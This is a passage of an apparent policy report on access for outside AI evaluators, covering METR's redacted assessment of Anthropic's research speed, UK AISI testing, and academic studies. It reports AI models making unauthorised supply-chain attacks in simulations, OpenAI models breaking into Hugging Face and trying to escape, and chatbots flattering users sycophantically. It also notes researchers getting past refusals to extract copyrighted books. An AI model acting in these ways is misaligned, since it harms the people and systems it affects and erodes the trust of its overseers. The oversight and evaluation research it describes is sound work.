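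Newton-Rex is right that a legal power would help against a reluctant company, but it would help less against the US government. A law requiring developers to submit models to the institute before selling them in Britain would cover GPT-6.2 Astra, but it might not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic described as available only to a set of American organisations. If the United States banned the export of a model, as it briefly did in June, the company could comply with both governments only by staying out of the British market. Britain's bargaining power therefore depends on how much companies want to sell there.

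The European Union's experience also suggests that legal powers don't guarantee early access. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, and still could not see Mythos 5.1. This is weak evidence, because the European Commission, not ENISA, holds the enforcement powers under the AI Act.

Other countries also lose when the institute is shut out. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and said that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. UK AISI also publishes more than CAISI, so the public may learn nothing from pre-release testing if only the Americans do it.

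The institute can test open-weight models without anyone's consent, as it did with Kimi K3, and it can use commercial models after release like any other customer. If it had to rely on these options, it would find faults later and would usually have to test with the safeguards on.

### Too close to industry, or too narrow

Like evaluators in Washington, the institute depends on the companies' goodwill, which gives them a way to capture it. It also has personal and financial links to them. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming the institute's chief scientist, and Anthropic is a partner in the Alignment Project.

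But the institute has published unflattering results. Besides the August incident report, it announced on 28 September that in simulations GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI still gave the institute GPT-6.2 Astra about six weeks later. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 soon after the institute had reported on Mythos 5, but the White House's policy is a likelier explanation than retaliation, for which nobody has produced evidence.

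These publications are reassuring about the findings the institute published, but readers can't tell from them whether it softened or left out others. The institute also has no power to approve or block a model's release, so it has never had to make the decision that would hurt a company most.

The objection that the institute's work is too narrow dates mainly from February 2025, when the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Critics can fairly complain that many people will suffer from a biased hiring system or a manipulative chatbot before anyone suffers from an AI-designed weapon. But the institute's work is broader than its name suggests. For example, its researchers took part in a large study of how chatbots change people's political opinions, published in *Science* in 2025.

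There is also a reasonable case for a state body to concentrate on what others can't do. Outsiders can look for many kinds of bias by sending ordinary queries to a public model, but few could get a model with its cyber safeguards off or the NCSC's help in designing a test. But specialising leaves everyday harms to people with less money and no early access, and the institute's best-known grant programme funds research on controlling advanced AI, not on bias.

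## METR at Anthropic and OpenAI: deep access with redacted results

METR falls between a government institute and a university group. It has no legal powers, but AI companies show it material they keep from almost everyone else. It publishes its findings, as an academic group does, though the companies can often remove parts of them. In November 2026 METR published a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Newspapers reported its conclusion the same day, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

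### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

AI companies increasingly use their models to write code, run experiments and analyse results. If better models speed up this work, they could help produce still better models, which would speed it up further. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and many worry that it could happen faster than efforts to keep the models under control. Testing a finished model can't show how far the process has gone, because most of the evidence is in the company's records and what its employees know.

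According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Their work was equivalent to that of two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a year of one person's work. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens (the units in which companies sell the use of a model), which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

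Some of this material was unusually sensitive because a competitor would learn a lot from it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which includes measurements from different stages of training, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding the company up, and forecasts of how a future model would perform.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR still could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR could see an unreleased model's scores, but largely had to trust that Anthropic had measured them properly and had not left any out. Interviews with 15 people provide a limited check on this.

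### How the estimate works

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The confidence interval covers only the statistical uncertainty within one method. When METR analysed the scores in other ways, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The lowest estimate would mean that Anthropic's pace of progress has barely changed since 2025, and the highest that it is now almost three times its earlier pace.

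Including models from all developers lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would give less reason to distrust 1.9. The difference is large enough to matter for policy, and METR's benchmark analysis does not settle which estimate is closer to the truth.

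METR judges that Anthropic is likely improving its models at around twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks (those with clear answers), though it would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes this judgement to "most" of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, so it wasn't unanimous. The judgement also provides little information about messier work. A point on the AECI index doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of usefulness, so models that improve twice as fast on the index do not necessarily become useful twice as fast.

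METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It is confident, according to Lorica, that faster growth in computing power is not the explanation, but thinks factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025. If that guess is right, AI alone would have raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times the old one, since 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

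An outsider could have partly reached this result from public information. Mowshowitz thinks that someone looking only at released models could still have argued that progress had not sped up apart from one jump, and that the unreleased models rule this out. But he also points out that Anthropic had already published an estimate of about 1.7 in the documentation for one of its Haiku models, and that adding the newer internal models raised it to 1.9. That increase is small compared with the width of the confidence interval. If access to Anthropic's files greatly affected METR's conclusions, it probably did so through other evidence, much of which the public can't see.

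### What Anthropic could remove

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR says it freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions". Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

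METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It says this table, together with notes in the text, covers every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, though some were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Readers can therefore tell roughly where the gaps are. This is much better than a report with undisclosed cuts, which would look complete.

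The AECI estimate is public, along with its interval and the alternatives that weaken it, so a sceptic can argue for 1.4 instead of 1.9. But Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, meaning whatever might stop research from speeding up even if AI did more and more of it, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is arguably the most important claim in the assessment, because it concerns what happens next, but the redaction leaves a sceptic very little evidence to argue with.

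Outsiders can't tell whether the redacted evidence would make the conclusion look stronger or weaker. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to make publicly. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about how to put it together.

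### Earlier agreements

METR had worked under companies' redaction rights before, and the redactions had usually done less damage. After it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato wrote that the public version omitted details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report to OpenAI, and that none of this affected the conclusions. That year, Anthropic let METR read both the full and redacted drafts of a report on the risk that Anthropic's models would commit sabotage, and answered METR's requests for more evidence. For the assessment of four companies in early 2026, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

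Anthropic had more control over METR's text about Claude Mythos 5.1, a model the company reportedly did not let UK AISI test before release. METR (2026) drafted a summary of its evaluation, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version. METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days of API access, half the time the EU Code gives as an example of a sufficient period.

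| Work | What METR had | Known effect of secrecy or company control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, 2025 | Access that included the model's reasoning and a checklist of assurances | Some details missing, with no effect on the conclusions |
| Anthropic sabotage report, 2025 | Full and redacted drafts, and further private evidence | METR could compare the two versions |
| Four-company assessment, early 2026 | The companies' most capable internal models | Nothing else important missing, except where noted |
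| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview and ten business days of API access | Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR approved the result |
| Anthropic research speed, November 2026 | Eleven weeks of internal data and about 15 interviews | Most of the most informative evidence missing |

The November assessment lost the most evidence to redaction, probably because it examined how fast a company is improving its models. To show that, an evaluator needs the company's training measurements and plans, which are among the things it most wants to hide from competitors. By contrast, an evaluator can often show that a model will deceive its users by publishing what the model wrote.

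METR also often doesn't assess whether a company had good reason to withhold something under these agreements. When it reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR tried to mark where private evidence had informed its conclusions, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A redaction can matter and still be justified, and a company can use the same broad right to redact to protect a training method or to avoid embarrassment.

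### Two versions of the August risk report

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks from its models. METR read both the public and private versions of the August 2026 report, so it could compare them, which no member of the public could have done. Brinsa recounts that in the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator pointed to a 1.97-fold speed-up. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

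Anthropic's public sentence was defensible as a best guess, but a reader could not tell from it whether the company meant 1.2 or 1.97. The difference mattered because Anthropic uses a factor of two as a threshold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, under its safety policy, the company meets the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI could plausibly be the cause. Someone who read "not yet" in August might reasonably have thought the threshold was some way off.

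METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Around the start of November, Anthropic stated in its filing for a public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works for METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already met that threshold.

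The vaguer wording doesn't seem to have protected a trade secret. A rival can't train a better model by knowing that Anthropic's estimate was just under two instead of somewhere below two. To its credit, Anthropic gave METR the private version, and readers can now compare the two wordings even though Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's review. An evaluator that sees both versions of a document can correct a misleading summary, even when it can't publish the underlying data.

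### Parliament asks for the full version

The redactions soon drew the attention of Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee that had earlier listed gaps in British AI regulation. On 27 November he asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment by 4 December. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic could instead explain each redaction.

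Anthropic did neither. On the day of the deadline, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied that Anthropic could not provide the full report or the omitted information. She explained the redactions in general by saying that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. She also said that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and thought it right that the committee was examining the subject. White wrote, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess.

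Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in private. He wrote that his committee had to judge the risks to the country and needed the evidence to do so. He also thought Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

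White's reason is partly about safety, at least on Anthropic's view. If Anthropic's methods helped several rivals move faster, everyone would have less time to make the models safe. But this argument can justify withholding almost anything, since nearly every useful fact about how to build AI might help someone build it faster. It also does little to explain why a few MPs, who don't train models, can't read the evidence in private.

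MPs might leak a confidential copy, and parliamentary privilege protects them from being sued for what they say in debates, so a private confidentiality agreement would bind them less tightly than it binds METR. Anthropic could reduce this risk by letting the committee's members or a technical adviser read the document in a supervised room without keeping a copy. It could also release the redacted evidence after a year or two, when competitors have less use for it.

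Byrne can do little to compel cooperation. Commons committees can formally order people in Britain to produce papers, but Parliament has few practical ways to punish a refusal, especially by an American company. The US Congress has stronger powers, and Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic.

The refusal is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own proposals. White mentions in the letter that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Legislators can't sensibly set or enforce such a limit unless somebody they trust can measure the speed, and Anthropic is withholding evidence about that speed from them. A law could solve this by giving a regulator a right to the data.

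### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research had much shallower access when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's models, but they produced more open evidence. They had six days on site and the transcripts of the models' actions, but could not query the model involved.

METR calls the investigation "brief", and it left some obvious questions unanswered. The investigators had only transcripts, so they could work out what happened and what the models wrote at the time, but they had to be more careful about explaining why. With access to the model, they could have put it in a similar situation a hundred times to see how often it tried to escape, or changed one instruction to see whether that instruction had caused the behaviour.

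Their report explains the method in an appendix, but they did not publish their prompts or code, so an outsider could not simply rerun the analysis. Still, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, claims that a careful reader can interpret the report about as well as she can, a claim nobody could make about the Anthropic assessment.

The difference doesn't mean that OpenAI is generally more open than Anthropic. An account of models attacking another company's computers contains fewer training secrets than an analysis of how a company improves its models, and the victim already knew about the attack. But deeper access doesn't automatically give the public more evidence. Six days with transcripts gave outsiders a better basis for their own judgement than eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, though on a narrower question.

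### Bargaining over what evaluators can publish

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Reuters cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks, which were still going on in October.

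The companies worried most that evaluators working inside one of them would carry its secrets to another. One of the people said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

Having company staff watch evaluators and banning evaluators from working in two companies at once would both protect secrets, but they would make evaluations worse. An employee is less likely to tell an evaluator about a neglected safety problem if a colleague is watching. The ban would make it harder to compare companies, which is one of the best reasons to use an outside group. When METR assessed four companies in early 2026, it could ask each the same questions. A small organisation might not have enough qualified staff to repeat this with a separate team for every company.

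Another person told Reuters that evaluators may need information that companies regard as crucial intellectual property to judge a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments and redactions. The Anthropic assessment, which METR published three weeks later, is a clear example. Amodei's promise of "without editorial control" sounds like more than letting METR publish a conclusion after Anthropic has removed most of the best evidence for it. On a narrow reading, the redactions are still compatible with the promise, because METR did publish its key findings and Anthropic did not rewrite them.

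Anthropic started giving six METR employees company equipment and workspace in October but kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). More people and better tools may help METR reach more accurate conclusions, but they won't help readers check them if the redaction rights stay as broad as they were in November.

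### How independent METR is

If readers can't check the evidence, they have to rely on METR, so its independence matters more than it would for a report with open data. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have to step aside. Gyges suggests that, by that standard, METR would probably have to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic.

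Anthropic says that independent evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's unpaid work fits the financial part of this definition. The operational part is less clear, because METR says that AI companies have given it access and tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering. If a company withdrew these, METR could still study open-weight models and public products, but it could not repeat the November assessment. Anthropic's definition also doesn't seem to address friendships, which are Gyges's main complaint.

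The best evidence in METR's favour is that it has criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its employees used its models. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and cited its earlier research on how badly people answer such questions. It also thought Anthropic had neglected the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before automating it.

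Three months later METR was working inside Anthropic with more access, so this criticism evidently did not end the relationship. In November METR again disagreed with the company in public, this time about the early warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have publicly disagreed with it twice. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. That makes the finding a little more credible than one that confirmed what the team already believed.

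None of this rules out a milder bias. METR may leave out some criticisms or phrase them more gently than a stranger would, and readers couldn't tell. The finding that Anthropic is moving twice as fast is also not clearly against the company's interests. It alarms people who worry about losing control of AI, but a company about to sell shares may not mind investors hearing that its research is accelerating. METR's criticism of the February risk report is therefore better evidence of its independence than the November figure.

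Gyges's point about staffing is hard to dispute. Half a year of one person's work is not much for a question that the safety of a very large company's research may depend on. The six employees who started in October are an improvement, but still a small team.

The point about authority is the strongest. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. A bank can't send its supervisors away, and their agency can order it to change its practices. A company can send METR away, and METR can't order it to change anything. If a "check" means someone who can stop the company, Gyges is right that METR isn't one. METR can still be a check in a weaker sense, by finding things the company would not have disclosed and telling people who do have power over it. But that works only if those people learn enough to act, and Byrne's committee is not satisfied that it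 has.

### Whether a verdict can replace the evidence

Anthropic defends its approach as a substitute for publishing everything relevant to safety, which it says it can't do. Instead, it gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and "reasoned conclusions" with the public. In the November assessment, the public got the conclusions but less than half of the best evidence.

People can still learn something from a bare verdict, but how much depends on how far they trust its source. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. A competent, honest evaluator would report a doubling 80 per cent of the time if it were real and 20 per cent of the time if it were not. After such a report, the reader should raise the probability from 30 to 63 per cent. But if the reader also thinks there is an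 even chance that the evaluator is unreliable and would report a doubling half the time whatever the truth, the probability should rise only to 44 per cent.

A reader who distrusts METR can still look at the published AECI estimates and see that most of them point to some acceleration. That reader has no reason to give much weight to METR's finding about bottlenecks, because they would have to take METR's word for it.

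Cotra, a METR employee, makes the most developed case for openness. She argues that the science of how humans might lose control of AI is so immature that companies' claims are mostly too vague for anyone to verify. She therefore wants outside investigators to spend less effort certifying these claims and more producing concrete evidence, and to publish as much of that evidence as possible. She expects this to let companies learn in detail from one another's safety work, scientists outside the industry take part in setting standards, and everyone judge whether the evaluators did a good job.

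Cotra argues that readers will generally have to trust METR's honesty about what it saw, which is a modest request, but should not also have to trust its judgement on a difficult scientific question. METR says that several interpretations of the redacted evidence at Anthropic were plausible, so readers do have to trust its judgement there. Her essay appeared in September, while her colleagues were still working at Anthropic, and their assessment fell well short of her standard.

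Cotra doesn't expect perfect openness, because she accepts that evaluators have limited time and must negotiate over intellectual property. Her first benefit is that rivals can learn how to monitor their models from a detailed public account, but the same account may also teach them how to train better ones. This is Anthropic's reason for the redactions. It is most persuasive for training measurements and research plans, but weak for matters such as how close the company thinks it is to its own threshold.

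Others have raised related concerns about access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) considers how to ensure that access to AI companies produces useful results. EconoTimes, citing TechCrunch, reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, wants repeatable tests and expert evaluators as well as access. Her company was in early talks to evaluate Anthropic's models. METR's work supports these concerns, because the amount it saw in November was a poor guide to how much it could show.

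Whether a verdict is enough depends on what people want to do with it. The verdict put the subject in the news, although the first reports left out some of METR's caveats. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, omitting the restriction to well-specified tasks. Cotra was also able to argue that Anthropic had crossed its threshold, because she could use the published part of the analysis. The verdict is less useful to a legislator who wants to know whether progress will speed up again next year, since that depends on the bottlenecks.

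A second evaluator would help somewhat, even if Anthropic published nothing more. If another organisation examined the same redacted evidence, reached its own conclusion before seeing METR's and published any disagreement, readers would no longer depend on one group's judgement. An evaluator from the same shared office as METR, with the same friends and views about AI, would add much less.

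## What academics and civil society find from outside

Academics and civil society groups see much less than METR does, but no company can redact what they write about a public product. Three findings from 2025 and 2026 illustrate what they can do without another company's weights, activations or unreleased models. All three are successes, so they don't show how often outside research finds nothing useful.

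### A ranking that companies could game

Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can type a question, get answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. Journalists, AI companies and academics have followed the resulting ranking closely.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Between January and March 2025, before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private versions on the main ranking. Google tested ten, and academic laboratories tested none.

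Publishing the best of several scores inflates the result, because each score depends partly on which questions and voters a model happens to get. If a company tests N equally good versions and their measured scores are s₁ to s_N, then

E[max(s₁, …, s_N)] > E[s₁]

whenever N is at least 2 and chance affects the scores. In words, the expected best score is higher than the expected score of a single entry, even if all the versions are identical.

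The researchers tested this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of one of their own models, without telling the organisers they were identical. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The difference is within the margins of error, about 20 points either way, but a company could still have published the higher score. If those margins are the usual 95 per cent intervals, choosing the better of two identical copies raises the score by about 6 points on average, and choosing the best of 27 raises it by about 20. When the researchers submitted two different versions of another model, the gap was 38 points.

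Companies also get questions and votes from the site, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about 20 per cent of this data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30 per cent. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a test that resembles the Arena rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but it gained little on other tasks. A high rank may therefore partly reflect training on the kinds of questions the site's visitors ask.

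More than half of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies that benefited. They also used some data that Cohere had only because it took part in the ranking, so a university group could not have done all of this work alone. The paper's simulation results are hard to reconcile, since one passage reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and another reports about 50 points from testing 20. The test on the real site is better evidence than the simulation.

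Singh and colleagues believe their early questions helped prompt the organisers to publish their testing policy in December 2024. The organisers disputed parts of the paper when it came out, but other researchers still rely on it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites it in arguing that such rankings measure how persuasive typical users find a model's answers, not how well the model performs on long and consequential tasks.

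### Whole books from commercial models

AI companies defending copyright lawsuits have little reason to publicise how much of a book their models can reproduce. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured this for four commercial models in August and September 2025. They used ordinary API access, without output probabilities, and counted only long passages that matched the original almost word for word. The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

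| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to get past safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8 per cent | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8 per cent | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3 per cent | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 per cent | Yes |

The results for Harry Potter are not typical. The researchers tried eleven copyrighted books, most of them chosen because an open-weight model had memorised them, and most attempts recovered no more than 10 per cent of the text. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced almost all of two copyrighted books. The table can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each one.

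The low figure for GPT-4.1 is a minimum, because the model refused to continue after the first chapter and the test can't show how much more it had memorised. An examiner with access to the model's weights could investigate further.

Future plaintiffs can now cite this finding, and the published method behind it, in copyright cases. In two American cases, judges ruled that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, but noted that the authors who sued had presented no compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their work. A German court has ruled that memorised text can infringe copyright, though that decision is under appeal.

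Ahmed and colleagues told all four companies on 9 September and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the warning. By the end of November Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat product, but there is no evidence that it did so because of this research. The method still worked on some of the systems when the 90 days ended.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

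The third finding is that models are also sycophantic towards people who ask for personal advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models more than 11,000 requests for advice, accounts of personal conflicts and descriptions of harmful acts. The models endorsed the user's actions 49 per cent more often than people did. This seems to mean percentage points, because the human rate in one set of questions was zero.

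That set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the rate at which humans sided with the poster was zero by design. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases. The Decoder describes someone who had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The top human answer was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

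Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. Compared with the other group, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined conflicts. Participants trusted the sycophantic version more, which gives companies a commercial reason not to fix the problem.

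The experiments measured intentions just after one conversation, not whether anyone apologised. Every group received advice, so it is unclear how much the sycophantic chatbot raised people's confidence and how much the non-sycophantic one lowered it. Others can repeat much of the work because seven of the 11 models are open-weight and the researchers put their test questions online with their 2025 preprint. It is unclear whether any company has changed a model in response.

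Deeper access would not have improved this study much, since its main subject was people. Security bodies rarely work on such questions, though UK AISI has studied political persuasion.

### Bans, costs and moving targets

Outside researchers still partly depend on the companies. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the main companies' terms of service prohibited much of the work needed to find flaws, including getting past safeguards. Ahmed and colleagues had to get past safeguards on two of their four models. A company can close a researcher's account for breaking its terms, or sue.

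Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing work, and the artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. A ban can also stop a researcher's other projects, so some researchers choose milder subjects to be safe. This evidence comes from informal conversations among researchers and leaves out anyone who had already been deterred.

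Money is another obstacle. OpenAI's standard grant for researchers is at most $1,000, enough for five runs of UK AISI's hardest hacking test at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost.

Companies also change their products without saying exactly what they changed. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, found that most developers disclosed too little about model versions and the filters around them. If a chatbot refuses a question on Friday that it answered on Monday, an outsider can't tell whether the company altered the model or a filter. Once the company retires the model, outsiders can't repeat the test.

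Outsiders also can't see a model's internals or test it before release. Bucknall and Trager found that lack of access frequently limits research, and suggested a "research API". Without early access, researchers tend to find faults when millions of people may already be using the product.

### What company programmes offer in 2026

AI companies run several programmes for outside researchers, but the most generous ones are for using the models rather than examining them.

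| Programme | Who can apply | What they receive | Purpose and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Researchers at academic or other research organisations, and nonprofits that do research | Up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for a year | Studying safety and social effects; public models only |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Safety and alignment researchers | Free API credits | No unreleased or experimental models, under its 2025 terms |
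| Anthropic AI for Science | Any researcher | Up to $50,000 in credits per project | Using Claude for science |
| OpenAI free access for academics | Up to 100,000 selected academics, each with four collaborators | The company's advanced models, free through 2027 | Mainly science and mathematics |
| OpenAI Economic Research Exchange | Selected research projects | $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for an assistant, and data on how people use its products | Approved data only, under a confidentiality agreement |

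The smallest grant comes with few privileges. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* states that grantees must still follow the company's ordinary usage policies, and that anyone banned because of their research can appeal through the help centre. OpenAI reviews applications four times a year and takes another four to six weeks to pay, so someone who just misses a deadline could wait about four months. Anthropic says it can't include unreleased models in its safety programme because there are so many participants.

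Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes grants 50 times as large as OpenAI's maximum for studying models. Comparing two companies may exaggerate the gap between funding for using models in science and funding for studying them, but OpenAI's priorities seem similar. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to help scientists, mathematicians and engineers make breakthroughs. Some of these academics may use their access to test the model, but a chat subscription is poorly suited to sending thousands of standardised questions.

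The economics programme is the most interesting exception, because Harrington and Vermeulen found in 2024 that developers shared no information about how people used their models. OpenAI now offers some of that data to researchers it selects through its *Economic Research Exchange request for proposals*. Its staff also support "review, and dissemination", which suggests that the company will see the results before the public. People who study a public model through an ordinary account don't need OpenAI's approval to publish, although the company asks applicants for its $1,000 grants to read a publication policy first.

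In all these programmes, the company picks the recipients. Harrington and Vermeulen warn that companies can favour research that suits their own priorities or threatens their business less. Longpre and colleagues add that researchers who know someone at a company seem to have a better chance of being chosen.

### Safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues propose two promises that companies could make to outside researchers. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue over good-faith research. In the United States, this would mainly cover claims under laws against computer hacking and bypassing copyright protections. A technical safe harbour is a promise not to close researchers' accounts for such work, or at least to restore them after a fair appeal.

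Researchers would also have to report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), leave other people's data alone and avoid harming users. Anyone who broke these rules would lose the protection. The company could not be the only judge of good faith, because it could then withdraw the protection from any researcher who embarrassed it.

The technical promise is harder to keep, since a company's monitoring software may not be able to distinguish a researcher from a criminal. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities and nonprofits approve researchers, give them traceable access and take responsibility for that access. The company would also no longer choose the researchers.

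OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs schemes for reporting security flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that other companies can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). According to CyberScoop, it builds on the US Justice Department's 2022 decision not to prosecute good-faith security research. Researchers need commitments from both companies and prosecutors, because a company's promise can't protect them from prosecution. The EU Code's ban on retaliating against evaluators binds only the companies that sign it. Europe's law on platform data, covered in a later section, gives some researchers a legal right of access.

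Most AI companies are well behind these examples. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these, 36 per cent had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18 per cent mentioned AI risks. Among the companies that did address AI, most accepted reports of traditional security problems, but only 27 per cent accepted reports of jailbreaks and 17 per cent accepted reports of false statements by the model. Yet most of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues reviewed concerned harmful content. A researcher with a finding like Cheng and colleagues' would often have no official channel for reporting it.

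### Sending one report to everyone

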